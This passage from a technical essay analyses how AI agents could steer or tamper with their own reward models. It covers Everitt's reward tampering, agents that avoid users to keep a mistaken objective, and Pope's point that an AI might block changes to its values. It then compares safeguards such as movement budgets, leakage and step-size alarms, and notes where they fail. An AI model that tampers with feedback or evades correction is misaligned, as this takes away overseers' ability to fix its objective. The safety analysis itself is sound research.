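A learned step size could in principle have the same effect by itself. Suppose a delta-rule learner takes the prediction test with a separate step size for each number. The prediction that triggers the trick is for a number with variance 1. A step size of 0.3 makes that prediction follow the noise, which adds about 0.18 to the expected squared error and pushes the prediction above 0.5 about 12% of the time. If the other number has a variance of 4, the trick removes about 12% of that variance, or 0.47, from the expected squared error. An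 outer loop that compared step sizes by measured error would therefore select 0.3 over a step size near zero, even though the best prediction never changes.

IDBD and MetaOptimize can't directly discover this advantage, because their meta-gradients treat the data as unaffected by the learner. Population-based training compares the errors that actually occur, which reflect any effect the learner has on its data. The risk is therefore greater if engineers choose a reward model's step sizes by running several versions and keeping the one that agrees best with its users, since that may be the version that has changed the users most.

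### Reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. It distinguishes this from gaming, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward function without changing the process. An agent can tamper by rewriting the program that computes the reward or by feeding it false observations. It can also tamper with feedback by influencing the data that trains the reward function. Steering a reward model's step sizes through the choice or timing of feedback would be a form of feedback tampering.

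Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for rocks and the reward for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent maximises whatever reward it will receive later, so its best plan is to set both rewards to +1 and collect everything.

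An agent that judges its plans by its *current* reward function gains nothing by switching the tiles, but it still prefers rocks. If it foresees that visiting the user would make it collect diamonds later, it avoids the user and keeps the mistaken objective. If it instead plans as though its reward function will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

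An agent can interfere with a correction even if it gains nothing from a higher future reward. For a nearly frozen reward model, this could be more likely than an agent deliberately changing the model, which would require a long run of consistent feedback. To protect the model, the agent only has to prevent such a run.

Uninfluenceable learning removes an agent's incentive to push its objective in a particular direction, but not its incentive to learn the objective sooner. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. With error-driven step sizes, an agent might similarly press people for many ratings on one subject to reopen the relevant weights faster. This could be unacceptable even if the resulting objective is correct.

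### When steering is likely

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. They use causal diagrams to check for such goals. Tampering can be an instrumental goal only if a path leads from an action through the reward function to the agent's reward, and even then it may not be one. In the 2021 version of their paper, they judged that most agents at the time could not tamper seriously.

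Training must also take the benefit into account. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that, in general, an incentive has no effect on behaviour if it doesn't enter the agent's decision problem. If a reward model scores each answer once, immediately, and training counts only that score, an answer gets no credit for changing how the model scores later ones. But for the long-lived agents that Silver and Sutton envisage, rewards that arrive after the model has changed would count towards the value of the actions that changed it.

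How much an agent values the later rewards from changing its objective depends on its discount factor. By the earlier estimate, IDBD needs about 2,300 consistent updates to close half of a gap of 1 when it starts from a step size of 0.0001. Suppose the agent takes one step per update, and the change earns it one extra point at every step after those updates. At the start, the change is worth about 100 points with a discount factor of 0.999, but only about a hundred-millionth of a point with a factor of 0.99. Slow reopening therefore discourages steering by agents with short horizons but does much less to discourage those with long ones.

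*MONA* (2025) proves a version of this point. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while an agent whose training optimises only one step at a time does not. But the dilemma test shows that a designer cannot rely on a short horizon in the inner loop if an outer loop selects agents by their results.

A more basic objection is that trained agents may not try to maximise reward at all. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those need not be about reward. His example is a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens its tendency to notice and pick up rubbish. Even if the robot later understands that a button delivers its reward, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training never strengthened the thought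 of doing so. Such an agent would start steering its reward model only if it first did so by accident, or for some reason other than reward, and was then rewarded for it.

Turner also points out that theorems about agents finding the best policy assume much more exploration than a real agent could safely do. The gridworld agents of Armstrong and colleagues could explore that much because they had only 36 states and could repeatedly try both asking and not asking in each of 1,000 training runs. Their behaviour shows what the incentive favours, but it doesn't show that a large model would discover it.

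In 2023, Turner added a note saying that his essay was about policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. The restriction matters because other agents use reward differently. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. An agent that predicts the results of several plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward can steer without past practice if its world model accurately predicts how people's feedback will change its reward model and its planner counts the scores that come afterwards.

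Turner's argument also gives less protection against an agent that wants to keep its reward model frozen. In a footnote to the essay, the researcher Quintin Pope says an AI would probably want to control the reward button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it would not endorse. A robot that cares only about tidying up could have the same reason to avoid feedback that would reopen its reward model, since a different objective might lead it to tidy less.

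## What limits drift while leaving room for correction?

A reward model that can learn from honest feedback can also learn from false feedback or feedback that the agent has influenced. The most direct safeguard is to limit how much the model's weights can change in a given time.

### A movement budget

Under the delta rule, each update moves a weight by its step size times the error times the input. Suppose the error times the input never exceeds $B$ in size, and the weight's step sizes over some period add up to at most $A$. Then

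$$|w_{\text{end}} - w_{\text{start}}| \;\le\; \sum_t \alpha_t\,|\delta_t x_t| \;\le\; A\,B .$$

The bound holds for any data in any order. Autostep's overshoot bound gives no such guarantee.

Suppose a weight has an input of 1, and the designer clips every error to between −2 and 2 and caps the sum of the step sizes at 0.1 per month. The weight can then move at most 0.2 in a month, however many false ratings arrive.

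Honest corrections also become slow. If the right value is 1 away, the first errors are only 1, and a month of small steps closes about 9.5% of the gap. Closing half of it takes seven months, and closing 90% takes 23. An outsider who exaggerates can keep every error at 2 and move the weight by 1 in five months. Clipping the errors at 0.5 removes this advantage at first, since both then move the weight by 0.05 per month, but the honest correction now needs ten months to get halfway. (Clipping can also bias the estimate when rare, large errors are genuine, as it did for the capped critic described earlier.)

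A movement budget has to limit the sum of the step sizes, because a cap on each one lets the sum keep growing with more updates. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* recounts that Sutton originally suggested two limits for IDBD, a maximum step size and a maximum change of 2 in a step size's logarithm at each update. A change of 2 multiplies the step size by about 7.4, so the second limit alone would still let six updates raise it from one millionth to above 0.1. With a maximum step size of 0.001, 100 ratings add at most 0.1 to the sum, but 10,000 ratings could add 10.

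The budget also has to renew. The exponential schedule in the first example had a lifetime budget of about 100, and almost none of it was left by the time the target jumped. A monthly budget renews, but it limits only the speed of drift, so at 0.2 per month a weight can still move by 12 in five years.

Small movements can add up across weights too. If an answer has 10,000 active inputs of size 1 and each weight moves by 0.001, the answer's score can change by 10. A designer could instead set the budget on changes in score, measured on a fixed set of test answers.

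### Parameter drift and bursting

Control engineers encountered the same problem decades ago with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while they run. An autopilot, for example, might adjust to how a particular aircraft responds. In standard designs, each setting changes at a rate proportional to an error times a measured signal, which is very close to the delta rule.

By 1980, researchers had proved that several such controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the machine's structure, including how directly its output responds to the controls. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these controllers could become unstable when the machine also had fast dynamics that the designer had left out. In one simulation, a regular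 vibration disturbed the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a small, steady oscillation, but one of the controller's settings kept drifting until the system became unstable.

The vibration caused this drift by entering both the error and the signal that multiplies it. If the error is $a\sin\omega t$ and the signal contains $c\sin\omega t$, each sine term averages zero, but their product averages $ac/2$. With $a$ and $c$ both 0.1 and an adaptation rate of 1, the setting moves by an average of 0.005 per unit of time, or 5 after 1,000 units.

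Halving the disturbance halves both factors, so the drift is four times slower. This fits a finding by Rohrs and colleagues that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the remaining disturbance. They stress that a smaller disturbance still leads to instability if it lasts long enough. Slower adaptation does not guarantee stability either. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe a drift instability that arises from the slow adaptation process itself and does not occur in feedback systems with fixed settings.

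The output can look normal during the drift because different settings can produce the same output. In a commentary printed with the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström explains that when the command to the machine stays constant, a line of settings is in equilibrium, and disturbances push the settings along that line. A linear predictor has the same problem. If both inputs are always 1 and the target is 2, the weights 1 and 1 predict it perfectly, and so do 100 and −98. But if the second input drops to 0, the first pair of weights predicts 1 and the second pair predicts 100.

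Drift can also lead to bursting, in which long quiet periods alternate with sudden large errors. In *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), Brian Anderson found this behaviour in several widely used algorithms. According to Espana and Praly (1993), he suggested that it happens when the command signals are not "persistently exciting", meaning they vary too little to determine every setting. The settings drift until the controller produces large errors. These errors make the signals vary, which corrects the settings, and the drift can then begin again.

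A reward model could drift for the same reason. If the policy only writes answers that are both long and polite, ratings cannot show which quality people like. Rating errors that correlate by chance with small variations in length could push the weights on length and politeness in opposite directions while the scores stay about right. The scores would become noticeably wrong only when the policy started writing short, polite answers. This is an analogy with the control results, not an experimental finding.

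Åström suggests monitoring how much the signals vary. If they vary too little, the controller can add variation or switch adaptation off, following his advice "don't fit a model to bad data". For a reward model, engineers could add older and more varied answers to those that people rate, or pause updates until such ratings arrive. But Rohrs and colleagues warn that the added variation must outweigh the disturbance, so a few varied answers might not be enough.

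### Dead zones, leakage and projection

Control engineers also changed the update rule itself. One change, the dead zone, ignores any error no larger than a threshold $d$:

$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w + \alpha\,\delta\,x & \text{if } |\delta| > d,\\ w & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A dead zone skips the update when the error is no larger than a threshold $d$, so disturbances that never produce larger errors cannot make the weight drift. To set $d$, the designer has to know roughly how large the disturbances are, and real mistakes smaller than $d$ remain. With a threshold of 0.5 on a 10-point scale, a reward model that scores an answer 0.4 too high will never correct that score. An outsider can also get past the dead zone by making false errors larger than $d$.

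Dead zones work badly on single comparisons, where errors are large even if the model is right. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and the model predicts exactly that. The error is 0.4 when someone picks A and −0.6 when someone picks B. A threshold of 0.5 discards all the choices of A and keeps all the choices of B, so it pushes the prediction down to about 50%. Applying the threshold to the average error over many comparisons avoids this. If the model were right, the average over 100 comparisons would exceed 0.1 in size only about 3% of the time. However, each update would have to wait for 100 comparisons.

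Leakage pulls the weight towards a reference value $\bar w$, such as its value when the designers last checked the model:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(\delta\,x - \sigma\,(w - \bar w)\big).$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how strongly each weight is pulled toward its reference value. If the error times the input never exceeds $B$ and $\alpha\sigma$ is at most 1, a weight that starts near its reference value stays within $B/\sigma$ of it, however long training runs.

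However, leakage resists honest corrections as well as drift. If the reference value is 0, the input is 1 and honest ratings average 1, the weight settles at $1/(1+\sigma)$, which is 0.91 for $\sigma = 0.1$ but only 0.5 for $\sigma = 1$. With $B = 2$, false ratings could move the weight as far as 20 when $\sigma = 0.1$, but only as far as 2 when $\sigma = 1$.

A weight also loses its corrections when its input stops appearing. With a step size of 0.01 and $\sigma = 0.1$, half of a correction disappears after about 700 updates in which the input is 0. Designers can prevent this by moving the reference value after approving the correction. A frozen weight does not move, because the formula multiplies the pull toward the reference value by the step size.

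Ordinary weight decay is leakage towards 0, which would not keep a trained reward model near the version that its designers approved.

Projection lets the weights learn normally inside an allowed region $S$ and moves them back to its nearest point if they leave:

$$w \leftarrow \Pi_S\,(w + \alpha\,\delta\,x).$$

Suppose two weights may move up to 5 from a reference point at (0, 0), and an update would put them at (6, 8), which is 10 away. Projection moves them back to (3, 4), so no sequence of ratings can take them more than 5 from the reference point. If the right weights are inside the allowed region, projection does not bias them as leakage does, but it also does not limit drift within the region. If the right weights are outside, the model can never reach them.

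In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection to prove that an adaptive controller stays robust to dynamics its designer left out. The proof covers linear machines that do not change over time and whose internal state the controller can measure. When a setting is on the boundary of its allowed region, the controller has the properties of a linear system, which engineers understand much better, and the proof relies on this. A deep reward model meets none of these conditions, so only the limit on the weights carries over.

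Limiting how far a reward model's weights can move may not limit its scores tightly enough. If a linear model's weights stay within a distance $r$ of their reference values, an answer's score can change by up to $r$ times the length of its input vector. With $r = 0.1$, the score can change by up to 1 point for an input vector of length 10 and by up to 100 points for one of length 1,000. A policy that maximises the score may well produce the answers for which the allowed change matters most.

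### Rising step sizes as an alarm

The safeguards above don't depend on anyone monitoring them. Error-driven step sizes also give designers information they could use, because a frozen weight's step size should rise when its errors start pushing it consistently in one direction.

In *Examining the Use of Temporal-Difference Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta*, Günther, Ady and colleagues (2020) tested whether learned step sizes could reveal faulty sensors. They recorded 108 sensor readings from a robotic arm over 30 minutes of alternating five-minute periods of rest and movement. A separate learner predicted the near future of each reading. The learners used TIDBD with Autostep's normalisation and had 3.24 million step sizes in total, all starting at 0.00104.

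They then simulated two kinds of failure by replacing the data from the four elbow sensors. A stuck sensor gave an almost constant reading with a little noise, and a broken one gave only strong noise.

| Condition | Largest step size | Average step size for the elbow predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 0.00255 | 0.00065 |
| Elbow sensors stuck | About 0.005 | Higher than normal |
| Elbow sensors broken | 0.0017 for the elbow predictions, 0.0028 for the others | 0.00037 |

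The stuck sensors roughly doubled the largest step size, and step sizes rose even for predictions about working sensors. Günther and colleagues suggest that the noise kept activating different inputs while the value to predict hardly changed, so the learners had to learn to predict almost the same value from many different inputs. The broken sensors lowered step sizes, because strong noise gives errors with no consistent direction. An alarm that responds only to rising step sizes would miss a broken sensor, so it should also respond to unusual falls.

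TIDBD also limited the harm from the broken sensors. Its error on the other 104 predictions was about 2.5 times lower than that of ordinary TD learning with tuned, fixed step sizes. This is good evidence that step sizes carry information about faults. But the comparisons used the step sizes at the end of each run, so they do not show how quickly an alarm would go off or how often it would be false. With 3.24 million step sizes, false alarms could be common. If each step size had a one-in-a-million chance per day of setting one off, there would be about three a day.

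The perspective article *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* (Kearney, Günther and Pilarski, 2022) lists learned step sizes among several internal signals that an agent could monitor. Another is "unexpected demon error", a measure of surprise that filters out ordinary learning errors and random noise. Using both signals might reduce false alarms, but the article reports no new experiments.

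#### Review before movement

For a reward model, a rise in step sizes could trigger a human review. The timing of that trigger matters because a weight moves while its step size is rising. Suppose an IDBD weight has a step size of 0.0001, a meta-step size of 0.01 and a persistent error that starts at 1. By the time its step size has grown by a factor of 2.7, the weight has closed about 19% of the gap. With an initial step size of 0.000001, it would have closed only about 2% after the same growth.

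To stop the agent's reward model from changing before the review, engineers could keep two copies of it. The agent would train on a frozen copy while the second copy learned from new feedback. When the second copy's step sizes rose, reviewers would look at the feedback behind the change and decide whether to transfer the change to the frozen copy. The drift detectors that Korycki and Krawczyk describe work in two similar stages, but a second automatic signal replaces the human decision.

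Reviewers cannot tell from the errors alone whether the feedback is right, so they also need to know who gave the ratings and whether trusted raters agree. Honest corrections still get through, but the agent keeps training on the old mistake until reviewers approve each one.

The alarm also fails if nothing raises the step sizes, which can happen if raters are fooled by the robotic hand's fake grasp or if the agent avoids corrective feedback. Reviewers should therefore check some scores at random, even when there is no alarm.

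### Removing the agent's influence

An agent can still steer its objective within limits on movement, and a patient agent could move it by the full amount allowed every month. Two other proposals are meant to remove the benefit of steering.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to counter the incentives that population-based training had revealed. It trains several learners, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. With three learners, the first would move from copy 1 to copy 2, then to copy 3. If a learner changes its environment to make later rewards easier to get, another learner benefits.

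In the prisoner's dilemma test, the benefit of cooperating comes only in the next round. With swapping, that benefit goes to the next learner in the same copy, so cooperators look worse than their rivals and the outer loop stops selecting them. This works fully only if there are more copies than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, so that no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison.

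In both unit tests, context swapping brought the unwanted behaviour close to the level seen without an outer loop. The main exceptions were small populations with very frequent comparisons. With 10 learners and a comparison after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping did not work in the recommendation simulation. There were 20 recommenders and a comparison every 10 steps, so the failure probably wasn't due to having too few copies. One possible reason is that every recommendation changed the users, whichever recommender made it. Swapping doesn't prevent those changes, though it can stop a recommender from benefiting from the ones it causes.

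The method also assumes that the copies do not affect each other. Engineers could rotate versions of a reward model among separate groups of users so that no version could gain by making its own users more predictable. But the groups would still influence each other, because people in different groups talk to each other and read the same news. Rotation is also impossible for an assistant that serves one person for years, because there is no second copy of that person.

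#### Counterfactual reward learning

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope. If the agent must maximise whatever reward function is on the paper in an hour, it can write its own. If it must maximise the one that *would have been* there had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing a new one, because the new one is no evidence of what people would otherwise have written.

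In general, the designer picks a fixed default policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing or asking one particular person. The reward function is then the one that the learning process $\rho$ would have produced if the agent had followed that policy in the actual environment $\mu$:

$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\,P(R \mid h, \rho).$$

Here $\eta_\pi$ is the new learning process. The agent's real actions do not appear on the right-hand side, so they can help the agent learn the reward function but cannot change it.

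The comparison agent in the gridworld experiments used this method, and its default policy was to walk straight to the mother. Unlike the standard agent, it could not change its objective by avoiding the parents.

In a more realistic setting, the agent would have to infer what people would have said in a situation that never happened, so its answer would only be as good as its model of those people. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that the designers would have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely and decide a great deal in advance.

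Counterfactual learning can also exclude useful corrections. Under a default policy of doing nothing, nobody would see the robotic hand's fake grasp, so nobody would correct the reward for it. The designer would need a default policy that shows raters such behaviour and asks about it, but reward models often need to reopen learning because the policy has found something nobody expected.

A more practical, partial version is for the designers to choose at random, before the agent acts, which raters to ask and when to ask them. If half the raters always give 1 and the other half always give 0, the expected average is 0.5, even if the agent would prefer to ask only those who give 1. This removes the agent's control over who is asked and when, but its behaviour could still influence what the raters think.

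### Comparing the safeguards

None of the studies supporting these safeguards tested them on a reward model trained on human feedback. The last column of the table shows where the evidence comes from.

| Safeguard | What it limits | Does honest correction still work? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement budget | Distance moved per period | Yes, but slowly | Follows from the update rule |
| Dead zone | Drift from small errors | Only for errors above the threshold | Adaptive control |
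| Leakage | Long-run distance from a reference value | Partly, unless designers move the reference value | Adaptive control |
| Projection | Movement outside an allowed region | Fully inside the region, not beyond it | Adaptive control |
| Alarm and review | Changes that nobody has approved | Yes, after a delay, if the alarm goes off | Step sizes responded to simulated sensor faults; no test of the review |
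| Context swapping | The benefit of changing one's own future data | Yes, if the copies are similar enough | Worked in two unit tests, failed in a recommendation simulation |
| Counterfactual reward learning | The agent's control over its reward function | Only for feedback that the default policy would produce | A small gridworld |

Designers can combine several of these measures, because a limit on movement gives reviewers time to act. If a review takes two weeks and the designers can tolerate a change of 0.05 in a score, the limit should be at most 0.05 every two weeks. Once the reviewers approve a correction, they can raise the limit for the weights involved, so the correction can proceed faster than unreviewed changes.
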